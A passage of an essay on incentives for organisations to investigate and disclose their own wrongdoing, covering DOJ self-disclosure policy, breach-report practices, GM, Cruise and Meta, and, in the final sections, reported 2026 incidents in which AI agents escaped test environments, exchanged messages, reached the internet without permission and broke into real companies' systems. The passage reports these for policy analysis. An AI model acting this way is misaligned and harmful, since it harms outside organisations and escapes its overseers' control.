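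To cooperate fully, a company must hand over all the relevant facts it knows, including facts prosecutors haven't asked for and the names of everyone involved, however senior. It must also preserve documents and make employees available for interviews. It does not have to give up attorney-client privilege, so its lawyers' advice can stay confidential. To remediate, it must analyze the root causes of the crime, set up an effective compliance program, discipline the people responsible and their supervisors, and keep proper business records.

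Aggravating circumstances include especially serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm and a recent criminal record. The 2026 policy is harsher on repeat offenders. Any criminal resolution in the past five years now counts against a company, as does an older one for similar misconduct. Prosecutors can still decline to prosecute in these cases, but they don't have to.

Suppose a company's bribes earned it $10 million, and the federal sentencing guidelines give a range of fines that starts at $40 million. The 2026 policy then produces roughly these results:

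| What the company does (no aggravating circumstances) | Fine ($ millions) | Profits given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports promptly, cooperates fully, fixes the causes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reports in good faith but too late, then does the rest | 10–20 | 10 | 20–30 |
| Does not report, but cooperates fully and fixes the causes once caught | At least 20 | 10 | At least 30 |
| Does not report or cooperate | 40 or more | 10 | 50 or more |

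A company that reports too late usually also gets a non-prosecution agreement, under which the department brings no charges as long as the company keeps its promises. The agreement lasts less than three years, and the company does not have to pay for an independent monitor.

The department encourages companies to report possible wrongdoing before they have finished an internal investigation, and it expects updates if they conduct one. A company can therefore earn full credit even if its first report misses half the scheme, as long as it doesn't withhold facts it knows. A similar rule for AI developers would remove most of the danger that the lawyer in the opening example sees in an honest but incomplete report.

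### Ten years of revisions

The policy began in April 2016 as a pilot for violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bars companies from bribing foreign officials. A company that reported itself could get a 50% cut in its penalty, avoid a monitor and perhaps escape prosecution, as JD Supra reported at the time. The Justice Department made the pilot a standing policy in 2017, according to Covington's *DOJ's Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023), and extended it to the whole Criminal Division in 2018.

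The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2023) offered companies that reported themselves a presumption that prosecutors would decline to charge them. Prosecutors could set the presumption aside if, for example, executives had taken part in the crime or the company had made a significant profit from it. If they did bring a case, a company that had reported itself would get 50% to 75% off the bottom of the fine range, while one that had only cooperated could get up to 50% off.

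Companies that reported late gained little from this version of the policy. *Transparency in Criminal Division Enforcement*, a November 2024 blog post by Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, describes three cases. The chemical company Albemarle reported its misconduct before prosecutors knew of it, but not promptly enough to qualify, and got 45% off its fine. The software maker SAP never reported itself but cooperated well, and got 40% off. The commodities trader Trafigura didn't report itself either and cooperated slowly, and got 10% off.

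Albemarle therefore got a discount only five percentage points larger than SAP's. The cases differed in other ways, and Albemarle's decision to come forward also helped it get a non-prosecution agreement. Still, the gap was small for a company that had reported a crime the government might never have discovered. Argentieri changed the policy that day so that prosecutors would consider a late report made in good faith. She also removed significant profit from the list of aggravating circumstances, because a company often doesn't know at first how much it profited from a crime and might hesitate to report it for fear that the amount would be too large.

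In May 2025 the department replaced the presumption with a promise that it "will decline" to prosecute companies that meet the conditions, and it fixed the discount for good-faith late reports at 75%. Galeotti, by then head of the Criminal Division, said the aim was to make the benefits of self-reporting clearer. The 2026 policy replaced the fixed discount with a range of 50% to 75%, so the smallest discount for a late report is now the same as the largest for a company that never reported. A company that has already delayed too long therefore has less reason to report than it had in 2025.

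### How many companies came forward

Companies made nearly twice as many disclosures in 2023 as in 2021, according to a speech by Argentieri quoted in JD Supra's *Argentieri at ABA White Collar*. She also said that the published declinations were "just a fraction" of the self-reports the Justice Department was getting, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication for accountants. The largest group of disclosures concerned foreign bribery.

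The doubling is encouraging but hard to interpret without the underlying counts. If 2021 had unusually few disclosures, much of the increase could have happened under the old terms. The department announced its revised policy in January 2023, after new guidance on self-disclosure in 2022, so companies may have responded to either change or both. Argentieri was also defending her own division's policies. As with incident reports in aviation, even a reliable count would not show how hard companies were looking for misconduct.

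The published outcomes changed much less. Gibson Dunn found that the number of declinations in which a company gave up its profits had stayed fairly constant for four years, and that only six of the 74 cases in 2025 cited voluntary disclosure. The law firm Paul Weiss counted five declinations of all kinds in 2025 and called this an increase. These numbers are so small that one or two cases can change the apparent trend.

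Disclosures could have doubled without producing more declinations, because corporate investigations often take years, some disclosures turn out not to involve a crime, and some companies don't qualify. Gibson Dunn thinks the companies in the 2025 cases almost certainly came forward under the previous administration, so those outcomes can't show whether the 2025 revision worked. The 2026 policy is even newer. The department's new National Fraud Enforcement Division announced its first declination under that policy in July 2026, to Campus Eye Management, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses First DOJ Fraud Declination*.

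### Objections to the credit

One objection is that a company can't rely on credit that depends so much on a prosecutor's judgment. A company that never reported itself might get its penalty cut by 10% or by 40%, depending on how prosecutors rate its cooperation, and Cleary Gottlieb sees the wider range in the 2026 policy as a sign of how much discretion prosecutors still have. By contrast, a chemical company that joined EPA's 1991 program knew the penalty for each late study before it searched its files.

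The largest benefit is now close to a firm promise, but a company still has to persuade prosecutors that it reported promptly and that the crime was not too serious. It also has to confess before it finds out whether they agree. In February 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan offered to send qualifying companies a conditional letter within two to three weeks of disclosure, promising a declination. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the department's national policy appears to have replaced that offer two weeks later. The national policy is vaguer about timing, encouraging prosecutors to tell companies whether they qualify "as soon as practicable".

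Credit may also go to companies that would have been caught anyway. The department tries to prevent this by refusing full credit if it already knew about the crime or was about to learn of it. But executives who suspect that a former employee will talk next year can still report first and qualify. The department also makes an exception when an employee reports a crime both internally and to the department. Even if the department heard from the employee first, the company can still get a declination if it reports the crime as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of the internal report. Under this exception, prosecutors give up some penalties they could have collected, but companies have a reason to take internal reports seriously and act on them quickly.

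The objection that credit weakens deterrence is harder to answer. A company reports itself only if it expects this to cost less than keeping quiet, so credit makes crime cheaper for the companies that accept it. In the bribery example, a company with a 50% chance of being caught expects to lose at least $15 million if it keeps quiet and $10 million if it reports. The $10 million is its illegal profit, so reporting leaves it roughly where it started, apart from its legal bills. The students in Murphy and Stranlund's experiment had more accidents when the fine for reported accidents fell.

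But prosecutors can also charge the people who pay a company's bribes. Argentieri called holding individuals accountable the department's "number one goal", and a company that wants credit has to identify the employees involved. On the day the department declined to prosecute Campus Eye, it announced an indictment against the founder of a related eye-care practice, according to the law firm Bass Berry. A manager deciding whether to pay a bribe probably worries more about prison than about the company's fine. If disclosures let prosecutors convict more people, the policy could deter crime better overall even though companies pay less, but the published counts aren't enough to tell whether it does.

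### Whether credit gives a reason to search

Credit for disclosure can make searching worthwhile, but only if the company has a good chance of being caught. Suppose the company in the bribery example doesn't know whether anyone has paid bribes, and a search has a one-in-ten chance of finding some. If there are bribes, prosecutors have a 50% chance of finding them, and the company would then cooperate and pay $30 million after the full 50% discount. Staying unaware of the bribes would therefore cost it $15 million on average, while finding and reporting them first would cost $10 million. A one-in-ten chance of saving that $5 million makes the search worth $500,000. Without the extra credit, reporting would cost $30 million, and the policy would give the company no reason to search.

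If the chance of being caught rises to 80%, the search is worth $1.4 million. If it falls below one in three, keeping quiet is cheaper than reporting, and the credit no longer gives any reason to search. (The company may have others, such as wanting to stop an employee from spending its money on bribes.)

Higher fines for employees' crimes give a company more reason to look for those crimes, because it is liable whether or not its managers knew about them. Raising the fines for unreported incidents in state AI laws would not give developers more reason to look for incidents, because a developer can avoid those fines by not knowing that an incident occurred.

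Some people would go further and treat a deliberate decision not to disclose as an aggravating circumstance. The Justice Department's policy doesn't list it as one. A company that knew about a crime and kept quiet can get up to 50% off its fine for cooperating, the same maximum as a company that never knew. A heavier fine for deliberate silence would have the same mixed effect as the $100 million concealment penalty in the earlier AI developer example, unless prosecutors punished deliberate ignorance just as severely.

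Managers' interests can differ from the company's. A declination might save the company tens of millions of dollars, but to earn it the company must name the people involved and discipline supervisors who failed to notice the misconduct. A division head who might be one of those supervisors has little to gain from proposing a search for it.

Mergers avoid part of this problem, because the buyer's managers usually had nothing to do with the crime. Under the 2023 policy, the department could decline to prosecute a buyer that uncovered and reported misconduct at a company it was acquiring, even if there were aggravating circumstances at the acquired company. In June 2025 the department announced that, under its safe harbor for mergers, it had declined to prosecute White Deer Management, a private equity firm that had reported itself. Buyers already have to inspect a company before they pay for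 it, so the safe harbor mostly protects them from being penalized for what a careful inspection finds.

### What the compliance criteria add

The department's criteria for a compliance program come closer to requiring companies to look for misconduct. They include the program's budget, the experience, independence and pay of its staff, their access to senior leaders and the board, the quality of the company's risk assessment, and whether the company tests the program. A company with a hotline that nobody answers should do badly on these criteria. Under a pilot program that began in March 2023, every company that settled a criminal case with the Criminal Division also had to tie bonuses partly to compliance. Sixteen companies had agreed to do so by November 2024.

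A company can meet the policy's requirement for a compliance program after committing the crime. Under the 2023 policy, a company with aggravating circumstances could hope for a declination only if it already had an effective program at the time of the crime, and that program had identified the misconduct and led to the disclosure. The 2025 text dropped this condition, so more companies can now qualify, but the policy no longer gives a special reward to those whose own monitoring found the crime. Department guidance on compliance programs may still lead prosecutors to consider the earlier program, but the reward now depends less on whether the company was looking for misconduct.

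The records requirement may matter more to an AI developer than any other. To earn full credit, a company must prohibit the improper destruction of records and control the use of apps that delete messages automatically. Without this requirement, a developer could avoid awkward findings by deleting its logs every week, and would then have no logs to search if it were later offered leniency.

### Why a red-team finding is not a confession

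Suppose a red team finds that a model tries to copy itself to another server in 3 of 200 trials, but only after one odd set of instructions. Nobody is hurt, and the developer has broken no law. The Justice Department's credit for self-disclosure doesn't help this developer, because there is no crime to prosecute. If the developer is deterred from running the test, it must be by something else, such as the risk of a future lawsuit or bad press. A formal decision not to prosecute would reduce neither risk, since the department publishes these decisions and they don't prevent private lawsuits.

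The finding is also less certain than evidence of a bribe. A second team might fail to reproduce the behavior, or see it in 40 attempts instead of 3. If credit depended on prompt disclosure, the developer would have to decide which result made it "aware" of a problem. A cautious developer might report every strange output, leaving officials to find the few important reports among thousands of trivial ones.

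Remediation is also harder for AI developers. After a bribery case, a company can dismiss the manager, end the contract and change how it approves payments. A developer may be able to train an unwanted behavior out of its model without knowing what caused it, and then see it return in the next model. Prosecutors can reasonably expect a company to explain how a bribe got past its accountants, but a developer may be unable to explain why its model misbehaved.

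The comparison works better when people at the developer have committed a crime. If a log review showed that employees had falsified safety results to win a customer, this could be ordinary fraud, which the Justice Department's policy covers. A duty to report to a state AI office might not disqualify the developer from credit. The 2023 policy excluded companies with any existing obligation to disclose the misconduct, but the 2025 text excludes only those obliged to disclose it to the Justice Department. A developer that found the fraud could then report it to the department and hope that it declines to prosecute the company, although the employees could still go to prison.

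## Interviews and company cases

Interviews can show how an engineer and a lawyer settle an argument about whether to investigate further, which counts of disclosures and prosecutions can't. People who investigate computer break-ins have described such arguments in some detail. A company that discovers a break-in needs to find out quickly what the attackers did, and it routinely puts an outside lawyer in charge of the investigation.

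For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, the technical experts who reconstruct an attack. One researcher took notes rather than recording the interviews, because early discussions suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or lead them to withdraw. Participants could later correct a summary of the findings.

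### Investigating with a lawsuit in mind

A company sued in the United States normally has to give the other side its relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege is one exception, and it can cover communications with experts the lawyer hires to help. Work-product immunity exempts material somebody prepares because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the IT department commissions a report on a break-in, a plaintiff can probably obtain it, but the same report might stay secret if a lawyer commissions it. Courts decide by examining how the company ran the investigation, so lawyers try to run it in a way that will look right to a judge.

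| What courts consider | What lawyers do about it | What this can cost the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who hired and directed the investigators | Sign the contract, define the work and join any discussion of weaknesses | Questions pass through the lawyer, and short-lived evidence may disappear in the meantime |
| Whether the investigators also do the company's routine security work | Hire a firm that has never worked for the company | Investigators have to learn the network during the emergency |
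| What the report contains | Allow only facts and leave out recommendations | Technical staff have no document to support a request for money |
| Who has seen the conclusions | Restrict them to a few decision-makers | The people who know the systems best may never hear them |

From this point of view, it is safest not to write a report at all. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after 2020, when rulings in cases about Capital One and Rutter's made them doubt that courts would keep such reports secret. One of them estimated that about 75% of investigations had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that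 fewer than 25% now did.

Lawyers especially wanted to keep recommendations out of writing. One described investigators who give a client nine ideas for improving its security. If the client adopts three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next break-in, the written list becomes evidence of negligence. To avoid this, the lawyer would leave all nine out of the report.

Full reports often come from the investigations that offer the fewest lessons. Lawyers were more willing to ask for one if the company's security had been good, and less willing if it had been terrible or a lawsuit was likely. One lawyer said he ordered a full report only when nobody outside the company had been affected, because then there was no risk that anyone would see it.

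Investigators thought this did real damage. Reading a client a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is useless, and the employee who hears the advice may have left by next year. Many lawyers answered that a spoken briefing or a lawyer's memo was enough. Several others disagreed, and investigators said lawyers often garbled the technical advice when they passed it on.

Most of this concerns what companies write down. They still investigate, because they have to get the attackers out. But the lawyer also decides how far the investigation goes, and investigators said they were wary of suggesting tests the lawyer hadn't requested. One lawyer praised firms that have a good formula and "don't turn over every single rock". An AI developer that handled a log search this way would read only the logs around the episode it already knew about.

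These habits come mainly from fear that information will be used as evidence in court, not from fear of the penalty for incomplete disclosure. The lawyers also worried that information would leak, lead an insurer to refuse a claim, or prompt a regulator to investigate.

How much lawyers told regulators depended on what the regulator could do. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, because his clients had to deal with it on other matters. Many lawyers saw little point in complying with the Federal Trade Commission because they thought it either lacked the staff to bring a case or punished companies just as hard when they cooperated. A state insurance regulator said it could usually get what it wanted from insurers because it could threaten their licenses. Credible sanctions therefore helped officials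 obtain information, although another regulator said that most of the time there was no report to ask for.

The lawyers and investigators interviewed both had money at stake. Some law firms handle thousands of break-ins a year, mostly through referrals from insurers, and companies hire lawyers to run investigations in large part because they need secrecy. Investigators sell security services, and lawyers complained that the investigators' recommendations were often boilerplate advertising. Schwarcz and colleagues also didn't interview companies' own general counsels, who might have known of investigations that never started.

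### Tests before anything has gone wrong

Companies also test their defenses before a break-in, for example by paying someone to try to get past them. This is the closest equivalent in computer security to red-teaming, and the interviews provide much less evidence of a chilling effect on it. Lawyers find these test reports harder to protect from plaintiffs than investigations of a break-in, but most interviewees thought the danger that companies would test less was more theoretical than real. A few lawyers worried that the difficulty of protecting the reports might deter some clients from testing.

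Timing probably explains why the documents with the weakest protection aren't the ones that frighten companies most. An embarrassing test report hurts a company only if attackers later break in, use the weakness that the test found, and somebody sues. One lawyer considered that combination very unlikely and thought the benefits of testing outweighed the risk anyway. After a break-in, attackers may already have used the weakness. Schwarcz and colleagues note that most break-ins still don't lead to a lawsuit or an official case, but by then a lawyer is in charge and planning for one.

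Fear affects how testers write up their results. Several lawyers tried to prevent assessments that made a client look bad, and objected to bright red labels and dramatic warnings. One who received a particularly alarming assessment told the security firm to leave it as a draft. These lawyers thought the testers exaggerated to win more work, which may be true. But an executive who reads a toned-down report may put off a repair she would have ordered after reading the original.

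This suggests that the lawyer would be unlikely to object to an AI developer's routine red-teaming, at least until a model hurts somebody. The engineer's log search falls between routine red-teaming and an investigation after harm. Nobody has been harmed yet, but she has already found one episode of evasion, which gives her company a reason to consider the possibility of a lawsuit.

By contrast, companies that accept payment cards have contracts that require them to let a certified investigator examine any break-in that exposes card data and report to the card industry's standards council. After a break-in at the retailer Target in 2013, its lawyers accepted that plaintiffs could obtain the findings of this investigation, and supervised a second one whose findings stayed secret. The contractual duty ensured that a report existed, although the lawyers could still protect their client. Schwarcz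 and colleagues would give legal protection to investigations of a break-in but not to security tests done beforehand, because they found little evidence that fear of legal consequences distorts those tests.

### General Motors and the word "defect"

In 2004 a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a General Motors (GM) test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob. The ignition switch in the Cobalt and several other small cars turned so easily that it could slip out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine and could disable the airbags. Engineers knew about the stalling. People inside GM called the part "the switch from hell", according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM did not begin its recall until February 2014. By then the switch had caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, by GM's own admission.

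In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, the lawyer Valukas (2014) describes how GM handled a faulty ignition switch that made cars stall. One committee that considered the problem included engineers from many vehicle systems so that somebody would notice if a fault in one part affected another, but according to Valukas, nobody did. The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that staff treated the stalls as a matter of customer convenience. The problem passed through one committee after another, and Valukas could not work out who, if anyone, had the power to decide.

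The Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes a passage saying that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. The investigators found no order banning notes. Employees had apparently passed the rule on to each other over the years until everyone assumed it was real. If that's right, fear of legal trouble can affect what engineers record even without instructions from lawyers, and changing the official policy wouldn't be enough to remove that fear.

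GM's training slides from 2008 told engineers to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design" and "problem" with "condition", and to avoid "widow-maker" and "Hindenburg", as Fox Business' *GM to engineers* reported. The list of discouraged words had 68 entries. The slides explained that "defect" could be taken as a legal admission, according to the Washington Examiner's *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*. Engineers have a fair reason to avoid some of these words, since calling a car a Hindenburg in a memo doesn't help anyone find the fault. But a committee needs the words "defect" and "safety" to tell an urgent problem from an annoying one.

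GM employees were avoiding words like "stall" before the slides, because such words could attract the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) describes a draft bulletin about the switch which warned that cars could "stall". GM removed the word before sending the bulletin to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005.

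The wording also affected when GM had to report. As NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) describes the law, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the agency within five working days. A company can therefore know that a car stalls, and even why, without having made the decision that starts the five-day period. An engineer who writes "does not perform to design" records the fault but leaves that decision to someone else.

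GM admitted in the consent order that it had notified the agency too late, and paid $35 million. The law allowed a fine of $7,000 per vehicle, or about $15 billion for the 2.19 million cars in the recall, but capped the total for a related series of violations at $35 million. GM therefore paid about $16 per car. It also had to pay $7,000 a day for failing to answer the agency's questions fully by the deadline.

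The other terms probably mattered more. GM could no longer delay a recall decision on the grounds that it hadn't yet found a defect's exact cause or a way to fix it. For a year, it had to give the agency a monthly list of every safety issue under consideration in cars already on the road. It also had to use its training to disavow the advice about words, and to hand over the Valukas report, which its lawyers had marked as privileged. These terms address ways a company can know about a danger without formally deciding that one exists.

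The GM case is good evidence that people fear how their own documents could be used against them, but weaker evidence that this fear stopped GM from investigating, since the company examined the switch repeatedly and failed to act on what it found. Of the four deterrents, the fear of documents being used in court seems to have influenced the slides most, and the 2005 bulletin suggests that GM also wanted to avoid official questions. GM is unlikely to have worried more about a fine capped at $35 million than about lawsuits over deaths and the cost of a recall.

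Even the basic story is in dispute. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accuses Valukas in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) of leaving out material showing that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. If so, GM concealed a danger it understood, and confusion among its committees explains much less of what happened. An article in the ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, accepted some of the report's lessons but argued that others misunderstood what a company's lawyers can do.

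### SolarWinds and its security chief

In October 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Three years earlier, attackers had used a SolarWinds product to reach the company's customers, which is known as a supply-chain attack. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had lied about the company's security, including about several successful intrusions against Orion, a product the SEC called the company's "crown jewel". The SEC had never before sued an individual in connection with a cybersecurity incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*.

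To prove fraud, the SEC had to show that Brown intended to mislead or was at least reckless. A security team's own assessments are an obvious place to look for proof of what people at the company knew.

The court threw out much of the case in July 2024. According to Mondaq, it found that the company's notices to investors after the attack were not misleading, and that most of its earlier public statements were too vague to count as fraud. The court also found that rules about internal accounting controls did not cover cybersecurity. But it let the SEC pursue its claim about the company's Security Statement, a public description of its defenses, and the fraud claim against Brown for promoting it.

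That ruling gives a company less reason to fear an imperfect incident report and more reason to check any specific promise about its safety. The company can also describe its defenses vaguely, which is similar to the silence the LessWrong commenter expected from AI developers.

The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency says it did so at its own discretion and that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds called the outcome a vindication. The case ended after more than two years of litigation, with no penalty and no court ruling on whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

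This case combined two deterrents, the penalty for a false statement and the use of internal findings to prove it. It was unusual because the person at risk was also responsible for finding weaknesses. A company can pay a fine and continue operating, but a security chief who is sued personally may hesitate to commission a frank assessment. Sivesind (2025), in *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC*, described a wave of relief in corporate security offices when the case ended. The relief suggests that people had been afraid, but it doesn't show that any of them had cancelled a test. Fear of a recklessness charge might equally have led a security chief to order more tests.

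### Meta's discontinued study

The Meta case is the closest example of a company that stopped investigating its own risks. In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of how quitting Facebook affects people. Participants who quit for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off further work and did not publish the results, according to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

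School districts that sued Meta and other companies over harm from social media obtained Meta's internal documents through the lawsuit. The filings say that Meta internally dismissed the study's result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another asked whether Meta risked looking like the cigarette makers that hid evidence of harm, according to Firstpost.

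Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because it was flawed. According to Stone, as reported by Legal Reader, the study showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He described the study as a pilot for more complicated research.

His objection is serious. People know whether they are using Facebook, whereas a drug trial can hide from patients whether their pill contains the drug. Someone who has read a dozen articles about Facebook's harms may report feeling better after a week away because they expected to. A comparison group that keeps using Facebook doesn't solve this, because its members know which group they are in.

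According to the filings, Meta pursued no additional research after Mercury. A company might reasonably abandon a pilot that can't separate a real effect from an expected one, but it might also try a better design, especially if the question is whether its product makes people depressed. Meta may have stopped because the pilot was bad or because the answer was unwelcome, and the plaintiffs chose which internal messages to quote.

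The plaintiffs also say that Meta later told lawmakers it could not quantify the harm to teenagers, according to a summary in Particle's *Unsealed Filings Allege Meta Halted Study Showing Mental-Health Gains*. That statement may have been accurate if Mercury was worthless. Otherwise, Meta had given up research that could have made an estimate possible, and a law against false statements would do little about that.

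Three of the four deterrents could have played a part. A bad result might bring publicity, help plaintiffs in court, and weaken the company's defense against paying for the harm. The filings link the decision most directly to publicity, through the remark about the media narrative. Meta also had a simpler commercial motive, since it had no financial reason to find out that people feel better without its product. These deterrents and the commercial motive would exist even without a penalty for incomplete disclosure.

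A 2020 study later became evidence in a lawsuit, including an employee's unhappy-face emoji. This could still influence other companies, because a lawyer might conclude that a company should begin research only if it is prepared to finish it and act on the result, or that it should not do the research at all.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The car ran over her and stopped, but it didn't detect her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, as Local News Matters (2024) reported.

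Cruise filed the required crash report with NHTSA but left out that its car had started moving again and dragged a person trapped beneath it. This was probably the most important fact for a regulator, because a human driver had caused the first collision, while the dragging was the automated car's error. Without that fact, an official reading the report would have learned only about an unlucky accident.

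NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for submitting incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*). Two months later, Cruise admitted giving the agency a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it as long as the company keeps its promises. Cruise must also cooperate and send prosecutors annual reports.

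Officials punished Cruise for withholding something it already knew, not for investigating. After the false report, Cruise promptly conducted an internal investigation, which prosecutors counted in its favor, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. A fuller report of the same facts would have avoided both fines, so a company lawyer would be wrong to cite Cruise as a reason not to search old logs.

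Cruise couldn't have protected itself by staying ignorant. It had to report the crash whether or not it had analyzed the causes, and the crash happened on a public street and left a person needing medical help. Penalties for incomplete disclosure work well here, but a developer could stay ignorant of an incident recorded only in its own logs by not reading them.

The two fines totaled $2 million, about the scale of the fines in the state AI laws, but they weren't the most serious consequence. By January 2024, months before either fine, the crash had already derailed GM's plans for self-driving cars, and the Justice Department had opened its inquiry (Liedtke, 2024). Cruise most likely left out the dragging because it feared bad publicity and official action over the crash. The penalty for incomplete disclosure was the only deterrent against leaving it out, and it was too small or too distant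 to make Cruise tell the whole story at the start.

### Companies that leave no record

All four companies produced documents that outsiders eventually read. A company that never starts a project like Mercury gives plaintiffs nothing to find, so the most complete form of avoidance seldom appears in a court file. Companies that look for a problem, report it and fix it are also hard to see, because nobody sues them and few journalists would write the story. Cases like these can show how fear of documents changes what people write, or how a company might come to abandon a line of research, but not how often either happens. None of the four companies is known to have called off a search because it feared a fine for an incomplete report. That is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because they would leave few traces.

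Testimony has a different bias, since companies want lighter penalties and fewer documents in the hands of plaintiffs, and so have a motive to say that the law discourages safety work. The lawyers who described suppressing reports of break-ins are more credible, because they were admitting to something unflattering and investigators who dislike the practice confirmed it. But Schwarcz and colleagues state that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. A researcher could learn more by asking a sample of security firms how many reports they wrote in the years before and after the Capital One ruling. The closest figure in the interviews is one lawyer's recollection that the share of cases with a written report fell from about three-quarters to less than a quarter. That figure measures only the writing of reports, which can fall sharply even if investigators keep searching.

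## What AI developers did in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic ran almost the same search that the engineer in the opening example wanted. Its staff searched old test records for incidents nobody had noticed, and found three. Other developers learned of similar incidents that summer, some from their own staff and some from outsiders. They differed in how soon they told the public, and Google said nothing until a newspaper had the story.

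### How OpenAI learned about its own agents

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills. According to the technical report it published in August, a security tool alerted staff on July 19 to unusual activity connected with one such test. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its break-in. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face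 that the test was connected to the break-in.

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. In late May, a team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to similar activity in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

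Several people at OpenAI had looked at parts of the problem, but according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. If a reporting duty depends on what a company knows, the rule must specify whose knowledge counts. EPA's rule for chemical companies counts what individual employees know, so a similar rule might have dated OpenAI's knowledge to May or June. California's law uses the word "discovering", which makes it easier for a company in OpenAI's position to argue that it discovered nothing until July.

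### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and says OpenAI's announcement prompted it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all hacking evaluations the same day, after seeing signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organization's real systems. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation. The earliest incidents dated from April.

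On July 27 Anthropic notified the affected organizations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it had been using. Anthropic published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. In the incident Anthropic considers the most serious, the model obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

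The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. It does not give the sample's size, but even a large sample could easily have missed these runs. Reviewers who checked a random tenth of the runs would have had a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six. They would have had less than a 1% chance of catching all three incidents, because two of the incidents occurred in a single run each.

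Anthropic identified the incidents within a day of starting to search, so the effort involved probably wasn't what had delayed the search since April. A simpler explanation is that nobody had thought to check whether models were getting out of these tests until a competitor announced that its own models had. The economic models don't include this possibility, because the company in them already knows what it could look for and only decides whether to look. The engineer in the opening example also knew what to look for, because she had already found one episode.

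### What contractors and strangers found

Google heard about its incidents from Irregular at the end of July. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, Google's model had broken into the three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular. Google made sure the companies knew, but it told the public nothing until the Wall Street Journal reported the breaches more than a month later. Google then said it had thought public disclosure unnecessary because the model did no damage. Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security engineering at Google, said the model had thought the websites were part of the test and had stopped in all three cases.

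Irregular told Google after learning about the Hugging Face breach. It had probably also heard from Anthropic by then, since Anthropic contacted it on July 27. OpenAI's announcement therefore seems to have led to discoveries at two competitors, once directly and once through a contractor they shared. (The Irish Times also connects Irregular with the Hugging Face breach itself, whereas OpenAI describes that test as internal.)

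NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has said its AI systems also broke into places they shouldn't have. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

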